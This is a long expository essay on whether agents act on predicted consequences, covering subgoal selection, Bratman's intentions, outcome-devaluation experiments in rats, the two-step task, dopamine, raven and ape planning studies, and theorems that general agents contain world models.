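On a real robot arm that had to pick up and move a cup, the two-level planner succeeded in 70 per cent of 50 trials and the single-level planner in none. With a box, the success rates were 60 per cent and zero. In a simulated task of pushing a T-shaped block, the two-level planner scored 89 per cent and the single-level planner 84 per cent when the goal was 25 steps away. When the goal was 75 steps away, they scored 61 and 17 per cent.

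Unlike the key, these subgoals are represented as separate targets. The robot arm's low-level planner will keep planning towards its target until the level above supplies another. When the parcel robot uses the Bellman equation, nothing in the calculation marks the key as a target, and if the robot detected that the door was already open, its next calculation would leave the key out.

### Which states make good subgoals

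Even if an agent can score outcomes perfectly, a longer task soon has too many possible action sequences to search. With three choices at each step, there are 59,049 sequences over ten steps and almost 3.5 billion over twenty. Splitting a twenty-step task into two ten-step tasks can therefore avoid most of the search, provided the task is split at a good point.

Researchers in reinforcement learning often represent the pieces as *options*, routines that an agent can select as if each were one action. An option has a set of states where it can start, a policy to follow and a rule for when to stop. In *Optimal Behavioral Hierarchy*, Solway, Diuk and colleagues (2014) compared simulated agents in a grid of four rooms. An agent given ready-made routines for reaching the doorways found the shortest route much sooner than an agent that had only single steps. An agent given routines for reaching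 the corners of the rooms was slower than both. The doorways are *bottlenecks*, narrow connections between densely connected regions, and many journeys have to pass through them.

Solway and colleagues propose that the best way to divide up an environment is the one that lets an agent solve the tasks it will face there in the fewest attempts on average. To test whether people find such divisions, they taught forty participants the layout of a small town with ten locations. The participants never saw a map and learned only which three places were next to each place. They then chose a site for a bus stop, which they would be able to reach from anywhere while making deliveries. After a correction for chance, participants made the two locations at the town's bottleneck their first choice 4.4 times as often as the others.

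In a further experiment, 21 people judged whether a place lay on the shortest route between two others, and they answered faster when the place was at the boundary between two regions. Thirty-five people solved the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which disks are moved between pegs. At one point they could choose between two equally short solutions, one of which crossed fewer boundaries between the regions that the theory identified. Seventeen people mostly chose the solution with fewer crossings, and seven mostly chose the other.

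Bottlenecks as obvious as these cannot do much to separate theories, because almost every theory picks them. Correa, Ho and colleagues (2023), in *Humans decompose tasks by trading off utility and computational cost*, therefore used more varied layouts and made the effort of planning part of the theory. Suppose someone wants to go from work to the post office and rarely makes that journey. Going by way of a familiar café may be slightly longer, but it takes less working out. They wrote this trade-off as a Bellman equation with subgoals in place of actions:

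$$V(s)=\max_{z}\big[R(s,z)+V(z)\big]$$

Here $z$ is either a possible subgoal or the final goal, which has a value of 0. $R(s,z)$ is minus the sum of the expected length of the path from $s$ to $z$ and the time a search algorithm would need to find that path. The best subgoals therefore depend on how the agent searches. Splitting a route at its midpoint saves time for a systematic search, but it slows down a random walk, which might otherwise have reached the goal without passing the midpoint.

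Correa and colleagues computed the predictions of several theories for all 11,117 connected networks of eight places, then tested people on 30 of them. The 806 participants whose data they used each made 30 longer trips through one network, with short filler trips in between so that the most frequently visited place would not automatically look like the best subgoal. They then named the places they would aim for along the way. Among the theories based on the purpose of subgoals, the one that accounted for the computation needed for a systematic search came closest to their answers. A simpler rule came even closer by picking places with high *betweenness centrality*, which lie on many of the shortest routes between other places.

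The link between these answers and the routes people had taken was weaker. In 75.4 per cent of cases where several routes were equally short, people had taken one that agreed with the subgoal they later named, compared with 70.5 per cent expected by chance. The instructions had also mentioned that subgoals might be helpful. So the study is better evidence of which subgoals people choose than of how often they use subgoals.

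The theory also leaves a practical problem, since finding the best subgoals by brute force takes more computation than solving the task. In *Learning to Decompose*, Li and McClelland (2025) showed how a learner might acquire subgoals without that calculation. They trained small neural networks to produce shortest paths, using the same 30 networks of places. Where several paths were equally short, the training data had no bias towards any of them, but the trained networks more often produced paths through places with high betweenness centrality. This bias was small but consistent, and it did not appear in networks trained to wander at random or to visit every place once. Learning to produce efficient routes may therefore be enough to make a learner favour doorways, without rewarding doorways or searching separately for subgoals.

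The parcel robot needs to get the key because of how doors work, and it would need it however fast it could think. Other subgoals, such as reaching a doorway or a familiar café, can exist just because the agent has limited time to plan. An agent with unlimited planning time might pass the café, but it would gain nothing by aiming for it. The mechanism claim can cover both kinds of subgoal if it includes a penalty for planning time, but then prediction and reward from the world are no longer the whole explanation.

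### Intentions that resist reconsideration

The philosopher Michael Bratman argued in *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987) that an intention is a kind of commitment, which no ranking of options can capture. Once the woman at the roadworks decides to go by the canal, she stops comparing routes, works out how to get down to the towpath, and turns down a phone call that would slow her walk. She can still change her mind, but only if something gives her a reason to reconsider. A planner that recalculates at every step has no such commitment. It goes by the canal only while that route scores highest, and if two routes are almost equal, tiny changes in its estimates could make it switch back and forth between them.

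Calculating takes time, which gives an agent with limited time a reason not to keep reopening questions. Bratman gave limited resources as one reason for having plans, and another was that plans let people coordinate with each other and with their own future selves. An experiment in *Prospective Optimization with Limited Resources* offers some support. Participants chose a path through targets of different values that scrolled down a screen. When the targets moved slowly, participants could plan five steps ahead, but only if they followed the plan for all five steps before recalculating. When they recalculated at every step, they planned four steps ahead. The difference is modest and was inferred by comparing people with simulated players, but it does show people giving up reconsideration to get a longer plan.

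Engineers make the same trade-off. The planners that Liu and colleagues tested carry out up to five actions before they look again, and one standard version carries out 25. An option is even closer to an intention, because the agent follows it until its stopping rule ends it. If the agent also has a low-level planner like the robot arm's, it must then work out how to carry out the option, just as the woman, having decided, looked for the way down to the towpath. But nothing in this arrangement corresponds to her refusing the call, which would require the agent to check new proposals against the plan it is already following. The mechanism claim also needs a small correction, because such an agent selects actions by prediction only at intervals and carries out those actions in between.

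Limited computation explains why the woman doesn't reconsider her route, but it explains less when reconsidering takes no effort. Suppose a cyclist on the towpath tells her that the other route is clear and five minutes quicker. The limited-computation reply implies that she should switch, and most people would agree. If she has arranged to meet a colleague on the towpath, she has a reason to stay on it, but the planner can account for that reason by predicting that the colleague will be left waiting if she switches.

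Resisting temptation is harder for the prediction account to explain. Suppose a planner resolved last night to have only one coffee today, but at three in the afternoon she wants another. She has learned nothing new since last night, the choice is easy to work out, and by her present values a second cup is the better option. If she keeps her resolution anyway, she is not doing it to save computation. A defender of the account can answer that she expects to regret the coffee, or to trust her own resolutions less afterwards. This answer is testable, because it implies that she would give in if she were sure that neither would follow. If she held out even then, the defender could still add a fixed bonus for doing what one has decided to do. The account would then fit her choice, but only by adding the commitment to her values as an assumption.

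## Do animals act on predicted consequences?

The planning robot and the model-free robot make the same deliveries until the customer stops wanting parcels, so only then can an observer tell which one acts on a prediction. Psychologists have run similar tests on rats since the 1920s, first by putting food where there had been none and later by devaluing food that the rats had worked for. The results support the mechanism claim for much of what rats do, but they are less favourable to the origin claim.

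### Learning a maze for nothing

Tolman and Honzik (1930) ran hungry rats once a day through a maze with fourteen junctions. One group always found food at the end, and these rats entered fewer and fewer dead ends. A second group never found food and improved only a little. The third group found nothing for ten days and then found food on the eleventh. On the twelfth day these rats made about as few errors as the rats that had always found food. Tolman concluded that they had learned the layout during the unrewarded days but had no reason to use it then. Psychologists call this *latent learning*.

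The model-free robot could not have done what the rats did. Its updates pass value back one step per run, so a single meal would have changed its choice at only the last of the fourteen junctions. Some model-free methods credit all recent choices at once, but they would also have credited the wrong turns the rats took on the eleventh day.

However, the experimenters took the rats out of the maze when they reached the end, and that may have been a mild reward. If so, the rats could have learned a habit of making the correct turns, and the meal made them keener to follow it. The experiment by Gläscher and colleagues with abstract pictures avoids this problem because the participants did not choose their own buttons in the first session.

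### Spoiling the outcome

Outcome devaluation makes the test more precise. *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain* (Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson, 2005) describes the first successful version, which Adams and Dickinson published in 1981. Hungry rats learned to press a lever for sucrose pellets. The experimenters then gave one group pellets followed by an injection of lithium chloride, which makes rats ill. Another group got the pellets and the illness at separate times. After several rounds, the first group ate fewer pellets. Both groups could then press the lever again in *extinction*, when pressing no longer produced anything, and the first group pressed less.

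The test has to be done in extinction, when pressing produces no pellets, because a rat that presses, gets a disgusting pellet and then presses less may just be learning from punishment. To press less in extinction, the rat has to combine two things it learned on separate occasions, that pressing produces pellets and that pellets are now bad. A stored value for pressing would have stayed as high as before, so it would not explain why the rat presses less.

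Anthony Dickinson turned this reasoning into a definition. According to the lecture notes *Goal-Directed and Habitual Processes*, an action is goal-directed if it results from two representations, one of the causal relation between the action and its outcome and one of the outcome's current value. The two must combine "in a way that rationalizes the action". The notes match the first representation to belief and the second to desire, so the definition is close to Woodfield's and Malcolm's accounts of purpose, but an experimenter can test for each representation separately.

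This requirement is also modest. A rat can pass the devaluation test with only a stored link from pressing the lever to getting pellets, and that link counts as a world model even if the rat never imagines a sequence of future events.

Devaluation changes the second half of the definition, the value of the reward. To change the first half, experimenters use *contingency degradation*, which keeps the reward's value the same but stops the action from making it more likely. Each press still brings a reward as often as before, but a reward is now just as likely to arrive when the animal does nothing. Hammond (1980) found that thirsty rats working for water then pressed less often. This evidence is weaker than that from devaluation because rewards keep coming during the test, so a model-free learner could learn by trial and error that waiting is rewarded as often as pressing.

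### How much practice makes a habit?

Adams (1982) rewarded some rats with food pellets for 100 lever presses and others for 500, then made the pellets unappealing. The rats with less training pressed less afterwards, but those with more training pressed as often as rats whose pellets were still good, even though they no longer wanted to eat the pellets. Dickinson proposed that pressing is at first controlled by a link between the action and its outcome, and with practice becomes a habit, controlled by a link between the situation and the action.

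Habitual behaviour can be orderly. In *Stimulus control of habits*, rats learned to press one lever in response to one cue and a different lever in response to another. After the experimenters had made the pellets repulsive, the rats were tested in extinction, when pressing delivered no pellets. They still chose the right lever for each cue, and pressed as much as rats that still liked the pellets. They pressed less than the others only when pressing delivered pellets again. An observer who saw only the extinction test might have thought they were pressing to get sucrose.

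Long practice does not always have this effect, however. In *On the interrelation between alcohol addiction–like behaviors in rats*, rats that had pressed for alcohol in at least 100 sessions still pressed less when they had drunk alcohol beforehand, just as they had after 50 sessions. But in *Ethanol Seeking by Long Evans Rats Is Not Always a Goal-Directed Behavior*, pairing alcohol with illness did not change pressing in any of three groups after extended training. The two experiments devalued the alcohol by different methods, which may explain the different results.

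A rat that fails the devaluation test may also still be acting on a value, but an out-of-date one. *Motivational control after extended instrumental training* (Dickinson, Balleine and colleagues, 1995) reports experiments in which hungry rats learned to press a lever for pellets and then ate pellets when they were no longer hungry. This reduced pressing after short training but not after long training, which looks like habit. However, the difference depended on how many pellets the rats had eaten while hungry, not on how many times they had pressed. When heavily trained rats ate more pellets while not hungry, they too pressed less.

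Habits are even harder to produce in people. Tricomi and colleagues reported in 2009 that overtrained participants kept responding for food they no longer wanted, but *The evaluation of devaluation* lists several failed attempts to repeat the finding and adds another, a preregistered study that used money instead of food and found no effect of training. The paper suggests that earlier signs of habit came from devaluations that had not worked properly. Contingency tests gave a similar result in three preregistered experiments reported in *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans*. Some participants had three days of practice at pressing a key that raised their chance of reward. When pressing was then made to lower that chance, they cut back just as much as participants with little practice.

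Human habits show more clearly under time pressure. *Naturally disengaging control to reveal habits* reports that overtrained participants favoured their more practised responses when they answered within about half a second to a second, but that this effect was largely gone when they answered after 2.5 to 3 seconds. *The neural basis of habit formation measured in goal-directed response switching* similarly found that overtrained people were slower to switch to a new response. Habit and prediction seem to operate side by side in these people, with habit acting faster.

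Whether the mechanism claim holds depends largely on whether habits are goal-directed. Dickinson's definition excludes them. *Goal-Directed and Habitual Processes* argues that a habitual action is still directed at an outcome, because the connection behind it exists to bring about the sort of outcome that strengthened it. Wright takes a similar view of the rat at the empty dispenser. If habits do count as goal-directed, the mechanism claim is false of every habit. Dickinson's definition avoids this problem but makes the claim nearly true by definition.

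### Hungry, but not yet interested

Rats often don't work harder for food as soon as they get hungry, as a rat that plans should, given that hunger makes food more valuable. Lopez and Paredes-Olay (1999), in *Sensitivity of instrumental responses to an upshift in water deprivation*, recount how Balleine (1992) trained well-fed rats to press for a new kind of food and then tested them hungry, in extinction. Hunger had no detectable effect on pressing unless the rats had already eaten the new food while hungry. Similarly, rats that had learned to press while hungry kept pressing when full until they had eaten the pellets when full.

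Lopez and Paredes-Olay found the same with thirst. Their rats had tasted a flavoured drink either when thirsty or when not, and all of them learned to press a lever for it while they had free access to water. The researchers then tested four groups of seven in extinction. Thirsty rats that had drunk it when thirsty pressed more than the other three groups. Thirsty rats without that experience pressed no more than rats with plenty of water. Once the lever delivered drinks again, the two thirsty groups no longer differed, so the drink was equally rewarding to both, but one group had not learned beforehand how rewarding it would be.

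A further experiment tested whether that result arose because a familiar drink made thirsty rats more active in general. Each rat learned to press two levers for different drinks, only one of which it had tasted when thirsty. Given a choice while thirsty, the rats favoured the lever for that drink.

Dickinson and Balleine call this process *incentive learning*. It partly supports the origin claim, since the rats had to experience the reward before they valued it. But they tasted the drink in a different cage with no lever, so they did not learn its value by being rewarded for an action. The value they learned also depended on their bodily state, so a rat needs at least two values for the drink, one for when it is thirsty and one for when it is not.

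Some actions change before the animal tastes the food again, which is a more serious problem. Rescorla reported in the 1990s that a single pairing of a food with illness made rats avoid the action that had earned the food. Balleine and colleagues suspected that the distance between action and food mattered. They trained sixteen thirsty rats to press a lever and then pull a chain, or the reverse, to get sucrose. Eight became ill straight after their only session with sucrose, and the other eight six hours later, too late to connect the illness with the sucrose. The next day, when the actions no longer earned sucrose, both groups performed the first action equally often, but the rats that had become ill straight away performed the second action less.

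In the follow-up experiment, all the rats became ill straight away, and half of them then tasted the sucrose again. The extra taste reduced the first action but made no further difference to the second. The same rat can therefore, on the same day, treat sucrose as spoiled when it is one step away and as good when it is two steps away. Balleine and colleagues attribute the second action to a *Pavlovian* process, in which a signal for food draws the animal directly, whatever its actions achieve. They had earlier seen the same pattern in rats fed until they were full. The action nearest the pellets declined even though the rats had not tried the pellets on a full stomach, so no new experience of reward had lowered the pellets' value.

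### A craving for something that was always disgusting

The salt experiment is the clearest case. In *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"* (2013), Robinson and Berridge trained twelve rats to associate a metal lever, which slid out of the wall with a sound, with a squirt of water into the mouth that was three times as salty as the sea. Sugar water followed a second lever, and nothing followed the third. The rats shrank from the salt lever and sometimes flattened themselves against the opposite wall.

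After at least fifty pairings, the experimenters gave the rats injections that mimic the hormonal signals of salt deficiency. These rats had never been short of salt before. The next day, the experimenters presented the salt lever without any salt. The rats went to it the first time it appeared, and sniffed and gnawed it, although they had always found strong salt disgusting. They treated the other two levers as they always had. Several days later, when their salt levels had recovered, the salt lever partly repelled them again.

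Robinson and Berridge explain the change with an equation from Zhang, Berridge and colleagues (2009), in *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience*. For salt it takes roughly this form:

$$\tilde V(s_t)=r_t+\log\kappa+\gamma V(s_{t+1})$$

Here $\tilde V(s_t)$ is how attractive the cue is now, $r_t$ is the value learned from past experience, and $\kappa$ depends on the present state of the brain and body. The last term is the discounted value of what follows. During training $\kappa$ is 1, so its logarithm is 0 and the learned value is unchanged. If the learned value is −2 and nothing further follows, a $\kappa$ of 20 raises the total to about +1 without any new learning.

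The equation is incomplete, because a $\kappa$ that rose for every cue would also have made the other two levers more attractive. The rats must have remembered that this lever signalled a salty taste. So they could predict the taste and value it according to their present need.

This result supports the idea that behaviour depends on predictions, but it counts against the origin claim. Every update from the salty water had taught these rats to avoid it. A defender can say that rats inherit a rule by which salt is rewarding when the body lacks it, and that the brain applies this rule to the taste it predicts. *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding*, for example, computes reward from bodily need. But then the value comes from the inherited rule rather than from past reward.

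Still, approaching the lever did nothing to obtain salt, so by Dickinson's criterion it was not a goal-directed action. Robinson and Berridge contrast their result with earlier experiments in which salt-deprived rats did not perform actions that would have brought them salt until they had tasted it while deprived. Responses to cues also do not always change with the value of the outcome. Morrison, Bamkole and Nicola (2015), in *Sign Tracking, but Not Goal Tracking, is Resistant to Outcome Devaluation*, paired a lever with sucrose and then paired the sucrose with illness. Their rats approached the lever more than before.

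### People choosing in two steps

Experimenters can't easily deprive volunteers of salt or give them lithium chloride, so many studies of people use a task that Daw and colleagues introduced in 2011. A participant first chooses between two symbols. Each symbol leads to its own second screen 70 per cent of the time and to the other symbol's screen 30 per cent of the time. The participant then makes another choice on the second screen, and the probability that it pays drifts slowly during the session.

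Model-free and model-based learners choose differently after an unlikely transition leads to a reward. Suppose the left symbol usually leads to the blue screen, but this time it leads to the green screen and the participant wins. A model-free learner chooses left again because left was followed by a reward, whereas a model-based learner switches to the right symbol, which is more likely to lead to green. The seventeen participants did something in between. A reward made them more likely to repeat their first choice, but much less so when the transition had been unlikely. Daw and colleagues inferred that people mix the two methods, and other researchers later used the strength of the model-based pattern to measure how much an individual plans.

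The two-step task may not measure how much people rely on model-based planning. Akam, Costa and Dayan (2015) showed by simulation that a learner can produce the model-based pattern without consulting a world model. It only needs to remember where the last reward was and learn, by trial and error, a habit such as "choose right if green just gave a reward". Feher da Silva and Hare (2020) found that a simulated participant who always used a model, but had misunderstood the task, could appear to mix model-based and model-free learning. When they explained the task more fully, people's choices became almost entirely model-based. Kool, Cushman and Gershman (2016) also calculated that planning in the original version earned hardly any more money than not planning, so participants had little reason to make the effort.

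A person with an intermediate score may therefore not be partly model-free, and one with a high score may not be planning. Devaluation is a better test in this respect, because a rat cannot form a habit of responding correctly to bad pellets by practising only with good ones.

### What dopamine teaches

Since the 1990s the standard view has been that dopamine carries the reward prediction error. If so, dopamine should train values but not the world model. Sharpe and colleagues (2017) tested this in rats using an effect called *blocking*. Suppose an animal has already learned that cue A leads to cue X. If A and a new cue C then appear together before X, the animal learns little about C because it already expects X.

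Sharpe and colleagues set up this situation without any food. In some rats, they used light to activate dopamine neurons just as X appeared, which imitated a surprise. Later they taught the rats that X led to food. When these rats then encountered C alone, they went to look for food, although food had never followed C. The rats responded less to C after the experimenters paired the food with illness.

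If the burst of dopamine had simply attached a value to C, spoiling the food should have made no difference. The rats seem to have learned that C leads to X, which is part of a model of the world. Artificially activating dopamine neurons only shows what a burst of dopamine can do, but suppressing the same neurons impaired this kind of learning. Costa and colleagues found that natural dopamine release tracks errors about neutral cues, which also supports this interpretation.

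Jeong and colleagues (2022) went further and denied that dopamine carries a reward prediction error. On their theory, an animal that receives something important looks back for what reliably came before it, and dopamine signals that the animal has found a likely cause. In one test, they gave mice sweet drops at random moments. A prediction error should shrink, if anything, as the animal gets used to the drops, but the dopamine response grew.

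Qian and colleagues (2025) replied to Jeong and colleagues with a contingency degradation experiment. Mice learned that an odour predicted a reward, and then received extra rewards between trials. When the extra rewards came without warning, dopamine responses to the odour and anticipatory licking both fell. When a different odour preceded the extra rewards, neither changed. The theory of Jeong and colleagues predicts a fall in both cases. Temporal-difference learning explains the difference, provided the model suitably represents the waiting time between trials.

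The reply defends the prediction error but does not show that it concerns only reward. Dopamine may also be unnecessary for some kinds of wanting. In *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium*, dopamine neurons responded to salt differently depending on whether the animal needed it, yet blocking dopamine receptors in the nucleus accumbens, part of the ventral striatum, did not change the appetite for salt.

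### Ravens, apes and the case against planning

Mulcahy and Call (2006) let orangutans and bonobos choose among objects, one of which was a tool they could use to get a reward an hour or a night later. Kabadayi and Osvath (2017) gave ravens a similar choice between useless objects and either a tool or a bottle cap that they could later trade for food. In both studies the animals chose the useful object more often than chance, and the researchers concluded that they planned. Lind (2018), in *What can associative learning do for planning?*, simulated both studies with a learner that has no world model. It updates two memories after every step:

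$$\Delta v_{S\to B}=\alpha\,[u_{S'}+w_{S'}-v_{S\to B}]\qquad \Delta w_S=\alpha\,[u_{S'}+w_{S'}-w_S]$$

The first memory, $v_{S\to B}$, is the value of doing $B$ on seeing $S$. The second, $w_S$, is the learned value of seeing $S$. $S'$ is what comes next, $u_{S'}$ is its inborn value, and $\alpha$ is the learning rate. Value passes back through $w$ from the food to the person who takes bottle caps and then to the cap, much as it passes from the delivery to the key.

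The ravens had at least 35 practice exchanges before the test. With Lind's learning rate of 0.2 and a value of 6 for the good food, 35 successful exchanges raise the value of picking up a cap from 1 to almost 6, if we ignore a small penalty for acting. He gave the small, immediate snack a value of 2. So the learner chooses the cap over the snack without predicting anything, even though the choice looks like foresight and self-control.

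In simulations of 500 animals per experiment, Lind's learner reproduced the main patterns. It chose the useful objects well above chance, and the simulated ravens did better than the simulated apes, which had had less training and no chance to learn beforehand that the other objects were useless. When he removed $w$, the learner failed in both studies. Even with $w$, it underestimated how well the ravens did with the tool. It also overestimated how often the apes would bring the tool in a control condition where they got the reward without using it. The real apes brought it 2 times out of 16.

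Osvath and Kabadayi had defended the raven study by defining flexible planning as making decisions about futures beyond the reach of the senses, in areas for which the animal has no predisposition. Lind points out that his learner satisfies this definition. The definition is therefore too weak, but ravens may still be able to plan. Lind claims only that nobody can rule out associative learning as a full explanation. *Great apes can defer exchange* found that chimpanzees and orangutans could save an object and trade it much later, but concedes that the apes may have picked the object because training had made it rewarding.

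Defenders of animal cognition have looked for behaviour that learning from reward could not explain. The review *Macphail's Null Hypothesis of Vertebrate Intelligence* cites chicks that, with no experience of such problems, go round a barrier, moving away from what they want in order to reach it. This counts against learning from reward, but it is not clear evidence of prediction, because an inborn rule could produce the same behaviour, as one apparently does in the Portia spiders.

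Scrub jays, which store food, are a stronger case. Raby and colleagues (2007) had jays spend some mornings in a room where they got breakfast and other mornings in a room where they got none. When the birds unexpectedly received food to store one evening, they put more of it in the room without breakfast. Lind accepts that food-storing birds are beyond his model, which does not include changing needs, but he thinks he could add such needs as internal stimuli. He also suspects that these birds have inherited special abilities.

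A devaluation test could show whether the ravens act on predicted consequences. An experimenter could train them to trade caps for one kind of food, make that food repulsive with no caps present, and then offer the choice again without letting them trade. Lind's learner would still take the cap, because neither of its memories records which food the cap leads to. A raven that left the cap alone would be doing what Adams and Dickinson's rats did with their lever. Neither the ape study nor the raven study included such a test, and both rewarded correct choices throughout, so the animals could keep learning during the tests.

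## Does pursuing goals require a model of the world?

Lind's learner picks up the bottle cap without predicting anything. In the 1980s, Rodney Brooks's laboratory at MIT built robots that neither predicted nor learned. One of them, Herbert, roamed the offices collecting empty drink cans. It drove up to a desk and lined itself up with a can. The arm began to reach when the wheels stopped, and the hand closed when something broke an infrared beam between its fingers. The parts sent each other no messages, and none of them kept a map of the building. In "Intelligence without representation" (1991), Brooks argued that such a robot needs no model, because the world is its own best model and the robot can always look again.

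A robot built this way copes well when someone moves the can, because it has no outdated record of where the can was, but it struggles when it can't see something that matters. If the staff had decided to keep their cans, Herbert would have kept taking them, like Adams's heavily trained rats, until someone rewired it. The maze solver that follows the wall on its right has the same weakness.

Game-playing programs are harder to dismiss as evidence that pursuing goals doesn't require a model. *Goal-directed = Model-based RL?* takes its proposal from a reinforcement learning textbook, which pairs model-based learning with what psychologists call goal-directed behaviour, and model-free learning with habit. A commenter replied that several powerful model-free programs also seem fairly goal-directed, citing OpenAI Five, which beat the world champions at the team game Dota 2 in 2019; AlphaStar,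 which plays the strategy game StarCraft II; and AlphaZero with its search switched off. AlphaZero is the weakest example because, unlike the other two, its network learned by imitating the results of a search that used the rules of the game. The commenter concluded that habit and goal-directedness lie on a smooth spectrum.

The post concedes that a hard-coded wall-follower needs no model, but assumes that an agent that *learned* the rule would have inferred it from a model of mazes. Trial and error could also produce the rule. Another forum post, *What Environment Properties Select Agents For World-Modeling?*, defines goal-driven behaviour as requiring a goal, a world model and some way of running the model to search for good actions. On that definition, neither Herbert nor OpenAI Five could be a counterexample, whatever it did. The post then turns to the more useful question of what kind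 of environment would make these components necessary.

### What success at many goals implies

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved a theorem relevant to this question in *General agents contain world models*. Their environment has a finite number of states, at least two actions, and a fixed probability $P$ that each action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$. The agent always sees which state it is in, and it can get from any state to any other. The environment contains no reward. Instead, the agent receives a goal, and its policy depends on that goal.

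The simplest goals are to be in a certain state, or to take a certain action there, now, at the next step or eventually. These combine into sequences, such as "reach the hook, then reach the door", and into alternatives, such as "mend the machine or fetch an engineer". The *depth* $n$ of a goal is the number of subgoals in its longest sequence. The *failure rate* $\delta$ measures how far the agent falls short of the best possible agent. If $\delta$ is 0.1 and the best possible agent would achieve a goal 60 per cent of the time, this agent must achieve it at least 54 per cent of the time.

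Suppose an agent keeps to the failure rate $\delta$ on all goals up to depth $n$, where $n$ is more than 1. Richens and colleagues showed that an observer can then calculate an estimate $\hat P$ of any transition probability from the agent's policy alone, with an error of at most

$$\left|\hat P-P\right|\le\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

For a transition that happens half the time, a failure rate of 0.1 and a depth of 51, the bound is the square root of 0.5/45, or about 0.105. At a depth of 201 it falls to about 0.053. An agent with a failure rate of 0.9 would have to handle goals of depth 451 to reach the same bound of 0.105. So even an agent that usually fails must encode a good deal about its environment if its failure rate holds for long enough goals.

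The bound is loose for rare events. If $P$ is 0.01, the first agent's bound is about 0.021, about twice the probability, so the agent might behave as though the event never happens.

The parcel robot shows how an observer can infer a probability from a policy. Without the key, the robot gets through the door one time in five. An outsider who knows nothing about the door can set it a goal that covers its next 25 tries without the key. The robot meets the goal if it beeps first and then gets in at most $k$ times, or if it flashes a light first and then gets in more than $k$ times. Once it has signalled, it can't influence how often the door opens. Its only real decision is which signal to give, and to choose well it has to pick the one that goes with the likelier outcome.

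When $k$ is 4, the robot has a 42 per cent chance of getting in at most four times and a 58 per cent chance of getting in more often, so it should flash. When $k$ is 5, the chance of getting in at most five times is 62 per cent, so it should beep. The outsider tests each value of $k$ in turn, looking only at the first action. She sees the robot switch at 5 and estimates the probability as 5/25, or 0.2. Any true probability between about 0.18 and 0.22 would have produced the same switch, so a finer estimate needs more tries at the door. Each goal has a depth of 51, because it includes one subgoal for the signal at the start and two for each of the 25 tries (attempting the door, then getting in or not).

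If the failure rate is above zero, the agent may pick the less likely alternative when the two chances are close, since this only slightly lowers its chance of success. This can make the switching point less exact. At a failure rate of 0.1, the parcel robot would still have to switch at 5. At 0.5, it could switch at 4, 5 or 6, and the outsider's estimate could range from 0.16 to 0.24. She could recover the whole transition table by repeating the procedure for every state, action and result.

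The procedure works because the agent will accept many different goals. In a world with 20 states and 5 actions, a fixed policy for one goal is a list of 20 choices. That list holds at most about 46 bits of information, too little to specify the 1,900 independent probabilities that the transitions can involve. Herbert, the wall-follower and OpenAI Five each pursue one kind of goal, so the theorem does not apply to them. Brooks can accept the theorem and still maintain that his robots do their jobs without a model.

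The requirement for a world model also doesn't apply to agents with only immediate goals. In a second theorem, Richens and colleagues considered agents whose every goal is to reach some state at the next step. Such an agent can be optimal even though its choices can't be used to put limits on any transition probability. If the parcel robot is standing at the door with the key and has to be inside at the next step, it must know that turning the key works better than knocking, but not whether it works 90 per cent of the time or 9 per cent.

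Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of their procedure in a random world of 20 states and 5 actions, in which each action could lead to at most five states. They trained agents on between 500 and 10,000 steps of random movement, with ten agents per amount. Using goals up to depth 50, they recovered the transition probabilities with an average error of 0.157 from the agents with the least training and 0.034 from those with the most. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which breaks the theorem's assumption, but the error still shrank as the agents became competent at deeper goals. The test shows that the procedure can work even when agents have serious weaknesses. It is not evidence that model-free agents contain models, because these agents planned with a learned model, which the procedure had no access to.

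### A model that nobody consults

Suppose an engineer works out the parcel robot's best action for every goal and situation, stores the answers in a table and discards her calculations. A robot that looks up its actions in the table meets the theorem's conditions, and an outsider can recover the door's probabilities from the table, but the robot never predicts what the door will do. The theorem therefore doesn't directly support the mechanism claim, which is about how an agent selects its actions. Richens and colleagues write that they proved that the policy encodes a model, not that the agent uses it to plan. Their title fits that result better than the one in the conference proceedings, *General agents need world models* (2025).

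A table covering only the goals used in the proof is feasible, because the proof needs only a small set of goals for each transition. In the world with 20 states and 5 actions, 25 either-or goals for each of the 2,000 possible transitions make 50,000 first actions to store, plus a few hundred entries for finding the way back to each state. A cheap computer could hold that. A table covering every goal would be impossible in practice, because the number of goals explodes as they get deeper. This rules out a table only for agents whose competence extends far beyond the goals in the proof, as a person's does. It is reasonable to expect such agents to have some compact mechanism that generates the answers, and a world model is an obvious candidate.

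*What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) traces this line of work back to the *good regulator theorem* of Conant and Ashby (1970), which seemed to reach a similar conclusion from much weaker assumptions. According to the theorem, every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system, where a regulator is anything that keeps some outcome steady. But as Richens and colleagues point out, Conant and Ashby proved only that, under strong assumptions, a regulator that makes the outcome as predictable as possible must respond to each state of the system in a fixed way. They called this fixed set of responses a model.

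John Wentworth, a researcher who writes about the theory of agents, criticised that step in 2021 because the fixed response may be the same in every state. A bolt that holds a door shut in any wind keeps the outcome steady, so by this standard the bolt is a model of the wind. In Wentworth's own version, the regulator must store what it has observed before it learns which of many possible tasks it faces. If the tasks are varied enough, the best regulator has to store the probabilities of the system's possible states, given its observations. Like Richens and colleagues, he concludes that a model is needed from the requirement to be ready for many goals.

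An agent needs to know more to handle changes in its environment than to handle new goals. Richens and Everitt showed in 2024 that an agent that keeps performing well when others alter its environment in many ways must have learned roughly what causes what. Ceriscioli and Mohan extended this result in 2025 to tasks with a sequence of decisions. Suppose a lamp over the parcel robot's door is lit exactly when the door is unlocked. As long as nobody changes the wiring, the robot can pursue any goal in the building knowing only that the two go together. To cope when someone swaps the bulb or replaces the lock, it must also know which one controls the other.

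### Replies and extensions in 2026

The theorem of Richens and colleagues covers agents that see everything and never choose at random. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, removed both restrictions, provided the failure rate is below one half. That limit is needed because an agent that flips a coin between beeping and flashing always has at least half the best possible chance of success, and an observer learns nothing from its choices. Below one half, an observer can still find the switch by watching which action the agent prefers. The guarantee is weaker than for agents that don't randomise. For the same transition with a probability of 0.5, a failure rate of 0.1 and 25 tries, the error bound rises from about 0.105 to about 0.19. For agents that don't randomise, Cifuentes found a set of simpler goals, with only two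 alternatives each, that lets the observer's error shrink faster as the goals get deeper.

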